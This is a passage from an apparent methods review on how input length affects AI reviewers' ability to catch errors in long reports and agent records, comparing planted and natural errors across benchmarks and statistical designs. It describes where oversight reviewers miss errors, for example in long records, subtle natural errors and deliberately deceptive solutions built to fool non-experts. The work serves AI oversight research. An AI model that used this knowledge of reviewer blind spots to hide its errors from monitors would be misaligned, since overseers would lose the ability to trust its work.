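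Zhang and colleagues also divided their own records into five groups by length. The table gives the share of records in which three of the methods identified the exact step. ECHO, the strongest of the existing methods, combines views of the record at different levels of detail with a vote among several AI analysts. RCTA, their own method, summarises the record in segments, retrieves the original text of suspicious steps, and then checks whether the error was already present in an earlier instruction.

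| Steps in the record | Number of records | Whole record in one prompt | ECHO | RCTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–63 | 290 | 21.4% | 27.9% | 34.8% |
| 64–129 | 211 | 6.2% | 11.4% | 18.5% |
| 130–172 | 212 | 2.8% | 7.1% | 21.2% |
| 173–220 | 215 | 0.9% | 7.9% | 18.6% |
| 221–728 | 212 | 1.9% | 6.1% | 23.6% |

Most of the fall comes between the first group and the second, and RCTA shows no steady decline after that. The kind of task probably changes at the same point, so the fall doesn't establish that reviewers start to struggle at about 64 steps. Records of service tasks and web browsing average 55 and 59 steps, while those of travel planning, terminal work and software repair average between 166 and 287. The shortest group must therefore consist largely of service and web tasks. RCTA did better on software repair (38.3%), which has the longest records, than on service tasks (25.0%), which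 have the shortest. One possible reason is that the software agents logged explicit instructions to one another, which RCTA is designed to use.

Comparisons within one kind of task are better evidence about the effect of length than the pooled table. Zhang and colleagues split the travel-planning records into thirds by amount of text. ECHO found the right step in 13.6% of records in the third with the least text and 5.2% in the third with the most. In both travel planning and service tasks, all six methods, including RCTA, did worse on the third with the most text than on the third with the least. For web browsing, however, ECHO scored 27.1%, 32.2% and 18.6% as the amount of text increased, and the results for software repair varied by method. Even within travel planning, a record may be long because the request was complicated. Three different models also produced the travel records, and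 their mistakes may differ.

Detection can also be higher on longer inputs. In *StepBench*, Rahmani, Wu and colleagues (2026) used 6,885 sets of instructions from the how-to site wikiHow. In one test, they replaced a step with a plausible one from another set of instructions in the same category and asked models to name the wrong step. Gemini 3 Flash was right 68.5% of the time for four-step instructions and 80.3% for those with nine or more. But the much smaller Qwen3 4B's accuracy fell from 51.1% at three steps to 42.5% at seven or eight.

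Even the smaller model's drop in accuracy may not be a loss of ability. A random guess is right 33% of the time with three steps and about 13% with seven or eight, so the model's lead over chance grew from 18 points to about 29. Extra steps may make the purpose of the instructions clearer and the foreign step easier to notice. Rahmani and colleagues warn that their comparison can't establish this, because the longer instructions describe different tasks. The median length is also only four steps, so neither result is much evidence about a 200-step agent record.

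### The same error in an excerpt and in the full document

The most direct way to hold difficulty constant is to use the same error at both lengths. The experimenter gives the reviewer a short excerpt containing the error and, separately, the full document. Because the subject and the error stay the same, the experimenter doesn't have to measure their difficulty. Human reviewers should each see only one version, since anyone who has found the error in the excerpt will remember it.

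*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) compares models' results on a whole paper with their results on only the page containing the error, using the same instructions. It does this for 36 of the 91 errors in its SPOT benchmark, all of which researchers had acknowledged in their own published papers or preprints. The papers average about 13,000 tokens and 18 images. The table shows how much each model gained from seeing only the page. Recall is SPOT's name for the detection rate.

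| Model | Change in recall (points) | Change in precision (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +13.5 | +4.7 |
| o3 | +8.5 | +3.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +2.2 | +1.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning | +2.1 | +2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | −0.1 | −0.4 |

The two models that gained most were also the best at finding errors in whole papers. Qwen2.5-VL-72B found almost nothing in whole papers, which Son and colleagues attribute to a basic inability to detect such errors rather than to the papers' length. If a reviewer fails on the excerpt, its detection rate can't fall much further on the full document, so a flat curve isn't evidence that it handles length well.

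The sample has only 36 errors, so each one is worth 2.8 points of recall. Gemini's gain amounts to about five errors, and those of Llama and Claude to less than one. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may lose less in long papers. The gains in precision are harder to interpret because a single page contains less correct text for a model to flag by mistake, so precision could rise even if the model judged every passage exactly as before.

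Using an excerpt also changes more than length, mainly because it narrows down where the error is. Some of this advantage belongs in the comparison, since having to search more text is part of what makes long documents hard to review. But reviewers who know or can guess that every excerpt contains an error have a further advantage unrelated to length. To remove it, the experimenter should include error-free pages from the same documents and corrected versions of the faulty pages, and keep the proportion of items with errors the same for excerpts and full documents.

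A third condition, in which the reviewer receives the full document and is told which page to check, can show how much the search itself matters. Suppose detection is 80% for the excerpt, 75% for the full document with the page number and 50% for the full document without it. The extra text then accounts for 5 points of the loss, and having to find the right page accounts for 25. Domhan and Zhu similarly show the whole document but ask about one translated sentence. If most of the loss comes from searching, directing the reviewer through the document page by page should recover much of it without splitting the document.

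Cutting can also remove evidence, which makes the excerpt harder and may hide a real length effect. In the LongRCA travel record described earlier, an agent treats nightly lodging prices as totals for two nights. A reviewer who saw only the search result and the agent's note couldn't have caught this error, because the search result doesn't specify the unit. The excerpt would also need the rule that listed prices are per night. Son and colleagues avoided the problem by excluding errors that span several sections. They also excluded all errors in equations and proofs, because mathematical papers often rely on notation and results from other pages. They suggest that excluding equation errors is why o3, which was strongest on equations, gained less than Gemini.

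Using only errors that a reader can recognise from one page makes the comparison fairer but narrows what it can show. Long reports and agent records matter partly because their errors can depend on distant pages. An experimenter can include some of these errors by building the excerpt from every passage needed to recognise the error, even if the passages are far apart. Someone who hasn't seen the full document should confirm that the excerpt contains enough evidence. The excerpt still makes the task easier in one respect, because the reviewer doesn't have to find the relevant passages and connect them.

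The surrounding material may affect detection for reasons other than its length. Son and colleagues also tested models on 48 errors that were detectable from the text alone, after removing all the figures from the papers. GPT-4.1's recall rose from 0.5% to 8.4%, but o3's fell from 34.6% to 25.7%. A single page usually has fewer figures than a whole paper, so the gain from an excerpt may partly reflect the missing figures. Testing excerpts of several sizes, such as a page, a section and half the paper, would show whether detection falls gradually or drops when a particular kind of content appears.

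### Items that the reviewer can judge on their own

Some long inputs consist of many separate items, such as the entries in an expense claim or the references in a report. For these, the experimenter can test each item alone, keep only those that the reviewer judges correctly, and combine them into longer inputs. If the reviewer then misjudges an item in a longer input, it is unlikely to be because the item was too difficult on its own.

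Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, applied this method to sixteen language models. The eight tasks included deciding whether reviews were positive, identifying languages and solving sums. They kept only items that every model had answered correctly when given one at a time, then gave the models between 2 and 2,000 items at once and asked for a total, such as the number of positive reviews. Performance declined slowly at first and dropped noticeably above 200 items. With 2,000 items, every model gave the right total less than 20% of the time.

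More items also mean more tokens, so Chen and colleagues ran a second test to separate the two. They added a block of irrelevant sentences to each item, which raised the average item length from 136 to 326 tokens. For a given number of items, the success rate stayed about the same. In a further analysis, success correlated at −0.61 with the number of items and −0.37 with the number of tokens across all inputs, but the correlation with tokens was close to zero among inputs with the same number of items. For these tasks, the number of judgements mattered more than the amount of text. However, the padding was repetitive and labelled as irrelevant, so it may have been unusually easy to ignore.

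The tasks involved counting and adding, not finding errors, and the scoring exaggerates the decline. A model succeeded only if its total was exactly right, so its success rate would fall with length even if it judged each item equally well. For example, a model that judges each item correctly 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, gets every item right in 82% of 200-item inputs but only 14% of 2,000-item inputs. This isn't the whole explanation, because mistakes often clustered. When Chen and colleagues asked for an answer on every item, Grok 4 Fast made at least one mistake in 22% of tests, and those tests averaged 117 mistakes each. Scoring each item separately would also avoid penalising a reviewer who judges every item correctly but adds up wrongly.

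The same design would work for review. To change the amount of text, an experimenter could compare a 5,000-token report containing 10 claims with a 50,000-token report containing the same 10 claims. Comparing that longer report with a 50,000-token report containing 100 claims would change the number of claims to check. The reviewer should already have judged all the claims correctly in isolation, in both their faulty and corrected versions. If the screening used only faulty versions, a reviewer who flags everything would pass.

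Screening can create a false length effect because a reviewer sometimes catches an error by luck. Suppose a reviewer catches half of the errors 90% of the time and the other half 50% of the time. A single screening run passes 70% of them, but if the reviewer sees the same short items again, it catches only about 76% of those that passed. An experimenter who took 100% as the score for single items would therefore report a drop of about 24 points even if length had no effect. Screening each item several times reduces the problem. Testing the selected items again, both alone and in the long input, and comparing only these new results removes it.

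The risk is greatest for errors that a reviewer finds inconsistently, as AI reviewers did in SPOT. In that study, o3 found 18.4% of the errors in an average run but 37.8% in at least one of four runs, so a single run would have been a poor guide to which errors it could find. Chen and colleagues kept at least 89% of the items in each task, but the same rule would have discarded most of the errors in SPOT because o3 found so few of them. The resulting curve would describe only errors that are easy to catch in isolation, and length might affect the detection of subtle errors more or less strongly.

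### Matching short and long inputs

Often the experimenter has only existing records, such as last year's agent runs, and can't shorten them without losing evidence. The experimenter can instead compare short and long records of similar difficulty, ideally from the same task. If two agents attempt the same software repair and one takes 40 steps while the other takes 200, the subject and requirements are identical. However, the agents may have made different kinds of mistakes, and the longer run may be long because the agent became confused, so matching provides weaker evidence than using the same error at both lengths.

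When the tasks differ, the experimenter needs to measure how hard each error is to catch, apart from the length of the record. The success rate of the agents who did the work is easy to obtain, but it measures how hard the task was to do, and a very hard task can still produce an obvious mistake. A better measure is how often other reviewers catch the error in an excerpt that contains the necessary evidence. The excerpts should be similar in length for all records. If raters instead judge how hard the error was to find in the full record, their ratings will include the effect of length, and matching on those ratings will remove part of the effect the experimenter wants to measure.

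Matching also discards a lot of data. Suppose there are 50 short inputs (40 easy and 10 hard) and 50 long ones (10 easy and 40 hard), the same mix as in the earlier example. This allows only 10 easy pairs and 10 hard pairs, so 60 of the 100 inputs go unused. The expected detection rate is now 60% at both lengths, as it should be, but the standard error of the difference is about 14 points. Even if length had no effect, a result anywhere between a 28-point fall and a 28-point rise would be unsurprising. It is much more efficient to look for easy long inputs and hard short ones while collecting the data.

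### What statistical adjustment cannot fix

Statistical adjustment keeps all the records and corrects for difficulty afterwards. In the simplest form, the analyst calculates separate detection rates for easy and hard tasks at each length, then averages the two using the same weights at every length. With equal weights, the example gives 60% for both short and long inputs, and the false effect disappears. A regression model adjusts for several characteristics at once.

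Adjusting for difficulty fully removes the false effect of length in the example because the experimenter knows which tasks are hard. Suppose instead that the labels "easy" and "hard" are right only 80% of the time. The reviewer then catches 60% of the errors in short inputs labelled hard, half of which are really easy, but only 42% in long inputs labelled hard, 94% of which really are hard. The gap is the same size among inputs labelled easy, so adjustment reduces the false effect only from 24 points to about 18. Adding more records would make the estimate more precise but would not reduce the remaining false effect.

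Adjustment also can't supply comparisons that the data don't contain. If every long record comes from software repair and every short one from web browsing, we can't tell how much of the difference in error detection is due to length. A regression may still produce an estimate, but it will rest on an assumption about how reviewers would have done on short repairs and long browsing sessions. LongRCA Bench has this problem to some extent, since its service-task records average 55 steps and its software-repair records average 287.

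The result can also depend on which characteristics the experimenter balances. Rahmani and colleagues compared their main collection with 214 sets of instructions published in 2026, using only the categories that both shared. When they reweighted the scores so that both collections had the same mix of step counts, models' success at writing complete plans was 16.2 points lower on the newer set. When they balanced the length of the task description instead, the difference was 19.7 points. This second comparison relied heavily on a few short descriptions in the main collection, because only 73 of its 6,885 descriptions had six words or fewer, compared with 99 of the 214 newer ones.

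Finally, adjustment can't recover records removed before the analysis. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions they collected, mostly because no three of up to five annotators agreed on the result. This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it probably removed more of the difficult long cases than of the short ones, because annotators disagreed most on the hardest problems, which also tend to have the longest solutions. A length curve drawn from the remaining solutions could therefore be too flat. An experimenter can at least report the number of discarded inputs in each length band and recalculate the curve as if the reviewer had missed the error in all of them.

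## Choosing between planted and natural errors

The best way to control for difficulty is to put the same error in a short input and a long one, which is easiest if the experimenter plants it. But overseers have to catch natural errors. If reviewers find planted errors more easily, the measured detection rate will be too high at every length. If that advantage grows or shrinks as inputs get longer, the measured effect of length will also be wrong.

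### What each kind of error offers

An experimenter who plants an error knows what it is and chooses where it goes. The experimenter can also put the same error into inputs of several lengths and keep the unaltered text as the corrected version. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) added instructions to agents' prompts that made the agents err at chosen steps, then selected failed runs so that the errors fell mostly in the first, middle or last third. The errors in Who&When are natural, so experimenters can't move them, and the decisive ones tend to come early.

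Planted errors still need checking, because some of the changes may not be errors. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) examined 40 of the errors it had planted in research papers and judged 33 valid, five ambiguous and two not errors. A reviewer who rightly ignores a harmless change appears to have missed an error. Checking takes more work in a long document, because a qualification on another page can make an altered claim true.

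Natural errors show which mistakes people and models make, whereas an experimenter who plants errors has to guess. The 100 planted errors in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* come evenly from a range of categories, but nobody knows how common each category is in real papers. The first batch was so basic that AI models found the test trivial. It became hard only after several revisions, which included deleting important information from the papers. The level of a curve for planted errors therefore depends heavily on which errors the experimenter plants. Zubeldia and colleagues could have raised or lowered theirs by changing the mix of severities, since almost every reviewer caught blatant errors more often than subtle ones.

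There is also an intermediate option. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, a study of how researchers test the detection of false or unsupported statements by language models, divide errors by origin:

| Origin | How the errors arise | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | A model makes them while doing the intended task | The researcher has little control over their number or form |
| Semi-natural | A model makes them under conditions that the researcher has arranged to make mistakes likelier | The arranged conditions produce too many errors of one sort |
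| Synthetic | The researcher creates them, for example by altering a correct text | They may carry traces of how the researcher made them |

Synthetic errors are planted errors. A researcher might get semi-natural errors by withholding a passage the model needs to answer a question, or by selecting questions that models often get wrong.

*BugPilot* (2025) describes a semi-natural way to produce software bugs. An agent tries to add a feature to a program, and if the new code breaks an existing test, the researchers keep the result as a bug. They also told agents to insert bugs on purpose, which produced simpler and less varied ones. All three models tested had more trouble repairing the accidental bugs. The study did not test code review, but the result suggests that asking a model to insert errors is a poor way to get typical ones.

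### Real and planted bugs in the same hardware designs

Mahmud's RTLReviewBench includes an unusually direct comparison of planted and natural errors. For each of 42 hardware designs, it has a correct module, a language model's failed attempt containing a real bug, and a copy of the correct module with one small planted change. Twelve AI reviewers judged the modules one at a time, using the specification but without running the code.

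| | Real bugs | Planted bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty modules that reviewers accepted | 28 of 504 (5.6%) | 9 of 504 (1.8%) |
| Correct modules that reviewers rejected | 22.0% | 20.6% |

The reviewers missed about three times as many real bugs as planted ones. They rejected correct modules at almost the same rate in both tests, so a greater readiness to flag modules in the planted test does not explain the gap. The pooled figures give a signal-detection sensitivity (d′) of about 2.4 for real bugs and 2.9 for planted ones.

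Ten of the twelve reviewers missed more real bugs than planted ones. Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest, made nine of the 28 misses on real bugs and four of the nine on planted bugs. Without it, the miss rates are still 4.1% for real bugs and 1.1% for planted ones. The pooled difference is statistically significant, but the 504 reviews cover only 42 designs, so a few modules with hard-to-spot bugs could account for many of the misses.

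Mahmud suggests that a planted bug changes one visible symbol, while a real one sits in plausible-looking code written by a model. The type of planted bug also mattered. In 600 reviews covering the full set of 50 planted bugs, reviewers missed the bug ten times. Six of those misses involved bugs that swapped the two outcomes of a conditional expression. Reviewers missed this type 5.0% of the time, close to the rate for real bugs, so a set of only such swaps might have shown almost no gap between planted and real bugs.

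Labels for natural errors can be badly wrong too. Mahmud started with 120 designs, in which the twelve reviewers appeared to miss bugs 118 times. Half of those misses (59) came from six designs that worked the same as the correct versions and had failed the automated test only because of how the simulator handles timing and start-up. All twelve reviewers correctly accepted one of these designs. Removing the six cut the overall miss rate from 8.2% to 4.3%. It also removed an apparent blind spot in most reviewers, who had seemed to miss 30–50% of the bugs from one specially trained code generator. If such mislabelled cases are more common among long inputs, a reviewer who correctly finds nothing wrong will seem to miss more errors as length increases.

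Mahmud then checked whether the reviewers had flagged faulty modules for the right reason. Two AI judges read the explanations for all 1,309 correct detections in the remaining 114 designs, a third settled disagreements, and a person checked every explanation the judges had labelled false. The reviewer had named the real defect in 94% of cases. But Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the faulty modules and correctly explained only 41%. The check did not cover the planted bugs, so the comparison in the table uses only the reviewers' verdicts. This matters most for reviewers such as GPT-4.1, which rejected 59% of the correct modules in the main set and would therefore flag many buggy modules even if it had not understood the bugs.

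The modules in the main set have between 6 and 134 lines, with a median of 22. The result therefore shows that reviewers miss more real bugs than planted ones in short modules, but not how that gap changes with length. Suppose that reviewers missed 18% of planted bugs in much longer modules. If the gap stayed at 3.8 percentage points, they would miss about 22% of real bugs. If they still missed real bugs at about three times the rate of planted ones, they would miss about 56%. The data fit both predictions, which have very different implications for oversight.

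### When planted errors are harder to find

An older comparison found the opposite. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) tested reviewers at OpenAI on two sets of bugs in code written by ChatGPT. Paid contractors had inserted the bugs in one set. The other set contained natural bugs from ordinary training data, in answers that a human rater had scored low and for which the rater had described a clear problem. The inserted bugs were more severe on average, yet human reviewers found them harder to catch.

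The way the researchers assembled the sets probably explains much of this. They asked the contractors to check that an AI critic missed each inserted bug in at least one of three attempts, whereas a person had already caught every natural bug. The comparison was therefore between planted errors chosen for being hard to find and natural errors easy enough for a rater to notice, so it doesn't show how hard the average natural bug is to find. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge this difference.

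Using the same types of mistake in both sets might not close the gap between planted and natural errors. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to notice and correct mistakes in multiplication and in 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. A program inserted errors into correct working to imitate the mistakes such models make. For multiplication, 10,000 draws from the program exactly reproduced at least 95% of a sample of the models' own errors.

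The researchers then showed each trained model some working that stopped immediately after its first error, and recorded whether the model's next step was to declare a mistake. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of the program's errors but only 8% of those made by a version of itself trained on correct working alone. On multiplication, the rate fell from 83% to 20% for gemma-3 and from 100% to 78% for Qwen2.5.

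Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to context. The program put errors at random steps, whereas a model makes mistakes at steps it is prone to get wrong. The same steps may mislead a reviewer based on a similar model. The models tested were very small and trained to correct their own work, so the size of the drop is weak evidence of how well a current model reviews someone else's report. But the result shows that planted errors can be easier to find than natural ones even when their types and frequencies match. It is also a reason to test a reviewer on natural errors from several models, including some from its own family.

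### How one collection gets its errors

Many collections mix these methods. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, built five datasets of long answers for research on overseeing AI systems:

| Dataset | Source of the errors | How people checked them |
|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | GPT-4 corrupted expert solutions to problems in subjects such as mathematics and physics | Researchers reviewed each one and kept 95 of 187 questions |
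| GPQA Diamond Plus | GPT-4 drafted deceptive solutions to advanced science questions | Experts accepted 33 drafts and modified 165, aiming to fool non-experts |
| Adversarial MedQA | GPT-4 answered medical exam questions, which the researchers selected so that 80% of its answers were wrong | Two clinicians assessed each answer |
| CELS | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 argued for both possible answers to questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban | At least two experts assessed every sentence |
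| Python650 | GPT-4 put subtle bugs into correct programs, and the researchers kept those that it then failed to recognise | Test cases and two programmers, with a lecturer to settle disputes |

Under Belikova and Rykov's scheme, the TheoremQA, GPQA and Python sets are synthetic. The medical set is semi-natural, because GPT-4 made the mistakes but the researchers chose questions it got wrong. CELS is harder to classify, because the models produced the faulty sentences without being told what mistakes to make, but half the time they had to defend the wrong answer.

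The origin of the errors changes with the subject across these datasets, so if a reviewer does worse in medicine than in programming, either could be the cause. For Python650, the researchers also kept only faulty programs that GPT-4 had already failed on. GPT-4 and closely related models will therefore look worse on this set than on a random sample of similar bugs.

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) shows how much the mix of planted and natural errors can affect results. In one collection of failed agent records, 66.3% of the failures were planted. GPT-4.1 located the error in 54.5% of the natural failures, while a simple classifier based on word frequencies located it in 20.0%. But the two tied overall, because the classifier got 19 more planted failures right than GPT-4.1 did and 19 fewer natural ones. Subject matter may explain much of this contrast, since all the coding failures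 were planted and most of the others were natural.

In a separate test on only the non-coding agent tasks, a classifier that used the words of each turn scored 64.2% on planted failures, while one that used only the record's structure scored 44.6%. On natural failures, the word classifier scored slightly lower than the structure classifier, at 58.1% against 63.1%. This suggests that the wording revealed some of the planted errors.

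This problem also affects a length curve if short inputs contain mostly planted errors and long ones mostly natural errors. That can easily happen when an experimenter adds real agent records to an existing benchmark of altered short texts. Plotting the two kinds of error separately, as with easy and hard tasks, avoids the problem.

### Why the gap could change with length

A natural error often affects the work that follows it. In the LongRCA travel record, the lodging prices that the agent misread at step 73 still distorted the budget after later checks. If an experimenter planted the same mistake by editing only step 73 of a correct record, the final budget would still contain the right lodging cost. A reviewer who compared step 73 with the budget would find a contradiction that the natural version lacks.

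Other planted errors have no connection with the rest of the text. If an experimenter changes a date that nothing else depends on, the reviewer has one chance to notice. A natural error that spreads provides more chances. Suppose that a reviewer has a 40% chance of noticing a problem at any one affected passage in a short input and a 20% chance in a long one. An isolated planted error then has a detection rate of 40% in short inputs and 20% in long ones. If a natural error affects two passages in a short input and five in a long one, and the chances are independent, the rates are

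1 − 0.6² = 64% and 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

As the input gets longer, the detection rate for planted errors falls by half, while the rate for natural errors stays almost flat. The drop for planted errors correctly shows that the reviewer has become worse at noticing each passage, but using it to predict the detection rate for errors that spread through the text would give the wrong answer.

Contradictions produce the opposite bias. If a planted error conflicts with one later passage in a short report and ten in a long one, reviewers have more clues in the long report. The detection rate for planted errors may then stay flat as length increases, even though natural errors, which are consistent with the later text, become harder to catch. A natural error may also become more convincing because reviewers see the same wrong figure repeatedly.

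When an error spreads to later steps, a reviewer can also detect it without locating its source. For example, a reviewer might notice an impossible total at step 140 and blame that step, when the mistake occurred at step 73. As records get longer, reviewers could therefore keep detecting natural errors but name the right step less often.

For each error, the experimenter can count the later passages that repeat or depend on it and the passages that contradict it. If natural errors gain dependent passages as length increases and planted ones don't, the two detection curves measure different tasks. In a document, the experimenter can often remove this difference by editing the dependent passages by hand. For example, an experimenter who changes a price also changes every total that uses it, and keeps the original document as the correct version for comparison.

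When the input is a record of an agent's run, the experimenter can insert the fault during the run and let the agent carry on. In *Aegis* (2025), a program alters what an agent reads or replaces its action with a faulty one. *AgenTracer* (2025) describes a similar method that starts with a successful run, introduces a fault and keeps the result if the run then fails. The error can spread as a natural one would, while the researchers know where it started.

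Letting the agent continue after a planted fault is realistic, but it makes the runs harder to compare. The agent may take a completely different route after the fault, so the original run no longer differs from the new one only by the error. If the agent spends 50 steps trying to recover, the error also changes the length of the record, which the experimenter wanted to control. Keeping only failed runs excludes every error that the agent repaired. And if an agent's behaviour varies between attempts, the run might have failed even without the fault. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) inserted a wrong value into a tool request and compared the result with a clean run of the same task. Repeating both versions several times would show how often the fault changes the outcome.

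### What collections of natural errors leave out

A natural error can enter a dataset only after somebody has found it, as with the author-acknowledged errors in SPOT. Errors that nobody noticed are missing, and they are probably harder to find than the ones included.

This selection can hide a real decline, because finding errors is harder in long work. Suppose that short and long inputs each contain 100 obvious errors and 100 subtle ones. Annotators search both sets, and the experimenter then tests a reviewer on the errors that they found:

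| | Short inputs | Long inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors that annotators find | 95 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Subtle errors that annotators find | 60 of 100 | 15 of 100 |
| Reviewer's detection rate, obvious errors | 80% | 70% |
| Reviewer's detection rate, subtle errors | 30% | 20% |
| Detection rate for all errors | 55% | 45% |
| Detection rate for errors in the dataset | 61% | 63% |

The reviewer gets worse at finding both kinds of error, and the true detection rate falls by ten points. But the measured rate rises slightly, because the annotators missed most of the subtle errors in the long inputs. A larger dataset annotated the same way would have the same bias.

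When researchers collect errors from agent records, they often begin with failed runs, which excludes mistakes that left the final result intact. An overseer may care about those mistakes too, for example if an agent deleted the wrong file but still finished its task.

The experimenter can estimate how many errors have been missed by having two people search independently, much as ecologists estimate the size of a population by marking and recapturing animals. If one person finds a errors, the other finds b, and m of these are found by both, the estimated total is ab/m. If two people find 30 and 24 errors in the short inputs, with 18 in common, they have found 36 of an estimated 40. If they find 20 and 16 in the long inputs, with only four in common, they have found 32 of an estimated 80. The formula assumes that every error is equally easy to find. In practice, both people tend to miss the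 same subtle errors, so the true total is probably higher. A large difference between lengths in the estimated share found still suggests that the errors used at one end of the curve are an easier selection.

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* proposes a correction based on planted errors. If reviewers catch only 10% of the planted errors of some type, each natural error of that type that they find might represent ten. But this assumes that natural errors are as easy to find as planted ones of the same type, which is in doubt. The correction also fails for types of error that no reviewer catches. Seven of the 100 planted errors were missed by every system, and all seven were omissions.

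Natural errors also go out of date. The real bugs in RTLReviewBench's 42 designs came from Qwen2.5-Coder models, and the medical answers in *FindTheFlaws* came from an early version of GPT-4. Newer models probably make different mistakes, and an overseer needs to know about the errors current models make.

### A procedure for using both

Planted errors are the better default for the main curve, because only they let the experimenter hold the error fixed at every length. The experimenter should base them on a list of mistakes that current models have made, carry their consequences through the text and have a second person confirm that each one is an error. The same person or model should plant the errors at every length, and someone should reject the implausible ones. *BuggyMLE* (2026) grades the realism of bugs planted in machine-learning code from 1, for overt sabotage behind a made-up comment,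 to 5, for something very like an honest mistake.

A smaller set of natural errors can then serve as a calibration set. It should cover at least the shortest and longest inputs, and the people who search for the errors should spend as much time per page on long inputs as on short ones. The slopes agree if detection falls by the same amount for both kinds of error. Suppose it falls from 80% to 50% for planted errors and from 65% to 45% for natural ones, so that the falls differ by ten points. With 100 separate errors of each kind at each length, the standard error of that difference is about nine points, so the experimenter could not tell whether the slopes really differ. A calibration set of this size can detect only a large difference, and the conclusion should give the range of slopes consistent with the natural errors.

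A compromise is to recreate natural errors in new contexts. The experimenter collects errors from short work, where a thorough search is practical, and recreates each one in contexts of several lengths. For the lodging mistake, this would mean finding travel plans in which an agent had correctly multiplied a nightly price by the number of nights, replacing the total with the nightly price, and updating the budget. The experimenter can then choose where the error appears and has a correct version of each plan for comparison, and the mistake is still one that a model really made. Any bias in which errors the searchers found is the same at every length, because every length uses the same errors.

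A transplanted error may lose the circumstances that made the original mistake tempting, and Wu and colleagues' results suggest those circumstances can matter a great deal. Some mistakes, such as forgetting an instruction from 150 steps earlier, arise only in long work and can't be transplanted from short work, so the calibration set has to cover them. If detection falls equally for transplanted and invented errors but faster for natural ones, the likely causes are the lost context and these long-work mistakes. In that case, the experimenter should collect more natural errors from long work, because inventing more varied errors for short texts would not help.

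## Measuring and controlling how much planted errors stand out

Reviewers sometimes find a planted error without checking anything, because the passage looks out of place or makes an absurd claim. Such errors are easy to find in a text of any length, so their detection rate can stay flat as texts get longer, even if the reviewer has stopped checking claims by page 20. Differences in how much errors stand out may also help explain why Mahmud's reviewers missed about three times as many real bugs as planted ones. An experimenter who plants errors therefore has to measure how much they stand out and find out why.

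### Three sources of salience

Suppose a table on page 40 of a report about a city's buses shows that passenger numbers rose by 4%, and an experimenter changes the figure in the summary on page 2 to 6%. To catch this error, a reviewer has to compare the summary with the table. Other errors in the same report would take much less work to find.

Some errors can be detected from general knowledge alone. If the summary has the buses running 26 hours a day, a reader doesn't need the rest of the report to reject it, so the rest only adds text to read. Dycke and Gurevych (2025) give a less obvious example in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*. Spotting a mistake in the formula for softmax, a standard function in machine learning, mainly tests whether an AI reviewer remembers the formula. They suspect that such errors raised the detection rates in some earlier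 studies.

An error can also share words with the instruction to the reviewer. If the instruction mentions mistakes about "passenger growth", and that phrase appears only once in the report, a person can search for it. Language models are good at linking a question to a passage that repeats its words. Either reviewer then has only one sentence to examine, however long the report is.

Finally, the insertion may leave a trace in style, formatting or fluency. The new sentence might use American spelling in a British report, or fail to follow from the sentence before it. *Needle-in-a-haystack* tests, in which a model has to find a sentence hidden in a long text, have this weakness. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), a test of how well models understand whole novels, points out that the hidden sentence is easier to retrieve because it is unrelated to its surroundings. Extra pages may even help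 the reviewer by giving them more of the normal style to compare the sentence with.

A trace can appear in nearly every example of an error before a dataset's makers notice it. *ToolHACE* (2026) is a collection of correct and faulty replies from AI models that use tools. During quality review, its makers found that 99% of the examples of one kind of error ended with an offer beginning "Would you like". Reply length alone was enough to identify two other kinds. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that false replies tend to be longer, and that length alone often detects them as well as more sophisticated methods do. Planting errors by adding a clause may create the same length cue.

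### Why obvious and invisible errors both give flat curves

Salience affects the shape of a length curve as well as its height. The easiest way to show this is with log-odds. If p is the detection rate, the log-odds are

ln[p / (1 − p)]

If p is the detection rate, the odds p / (1 − p) are the ratio of catches to misses. A detection rate of 80% means four catches for every miss, so the log-odds are ln 4, or about 1.39. A rate of 50% gives log-odds of zero, and lower rates give negative values. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so the same drop can apply to an error that reviewers almost always catch and to one they almost never catch.

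Suppose that a longer input lowers the log-odds by 1 for each of three errors:

| Error | Detection rate, short input | Log-odds, short input | Log-odds, long input | Detection rate, long input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 99% | 4.60 | 3.60 | 97% |
| Intermediate | 50% | 0 | −1 | 27% |
| Nearly invisible | 5% | −2.94 | −3.94 | 2% |

The curve for the obvious error is nearly flat because the error stands out enough that reviewers usually catch it even in long inputs. The curve for the nearly invisible error is also nearly flat, because reviewers rarely catch it even in short inputs. Only the intermediate error clearly shows the effect of length. With 100 separate errors of each kind at each length, its 23-point fall would be about 3.5 standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. The other two falls would each be about one standard error, so an experimenter could easily conclude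 from either of them that length had no effect.

*NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models can use a sentence hidden in a long text to answer a question that shares almost no words with it. For example, the sentence might say that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question might be which character has been to Dresden, where the opera house stands. In a harder version, the question is about Saxony, the German state that contains Dresden. GPT-4o scored 99.3% on short texts and 69.7% at 32,000 tokens.

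They also restored shared words in two ways, using Llama 3.3 70B. Some questions repeated the wording of the hidden sentence. Others stayed indirect but listed the possible names, so the right name appeared in both the question and the text. The last column of the table uses unrounded percentages.

| Question | Accuracy at 8,000 tokens | Accuracy at 32,000 tokens | Drop in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
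| Repeats the sentence's wording | 98% | 98% | None |
| One step away (Dresden) | 84% | 56% | 1.4 |
| Two steps away (Saxony) | 57% | 26% | 1.3 |
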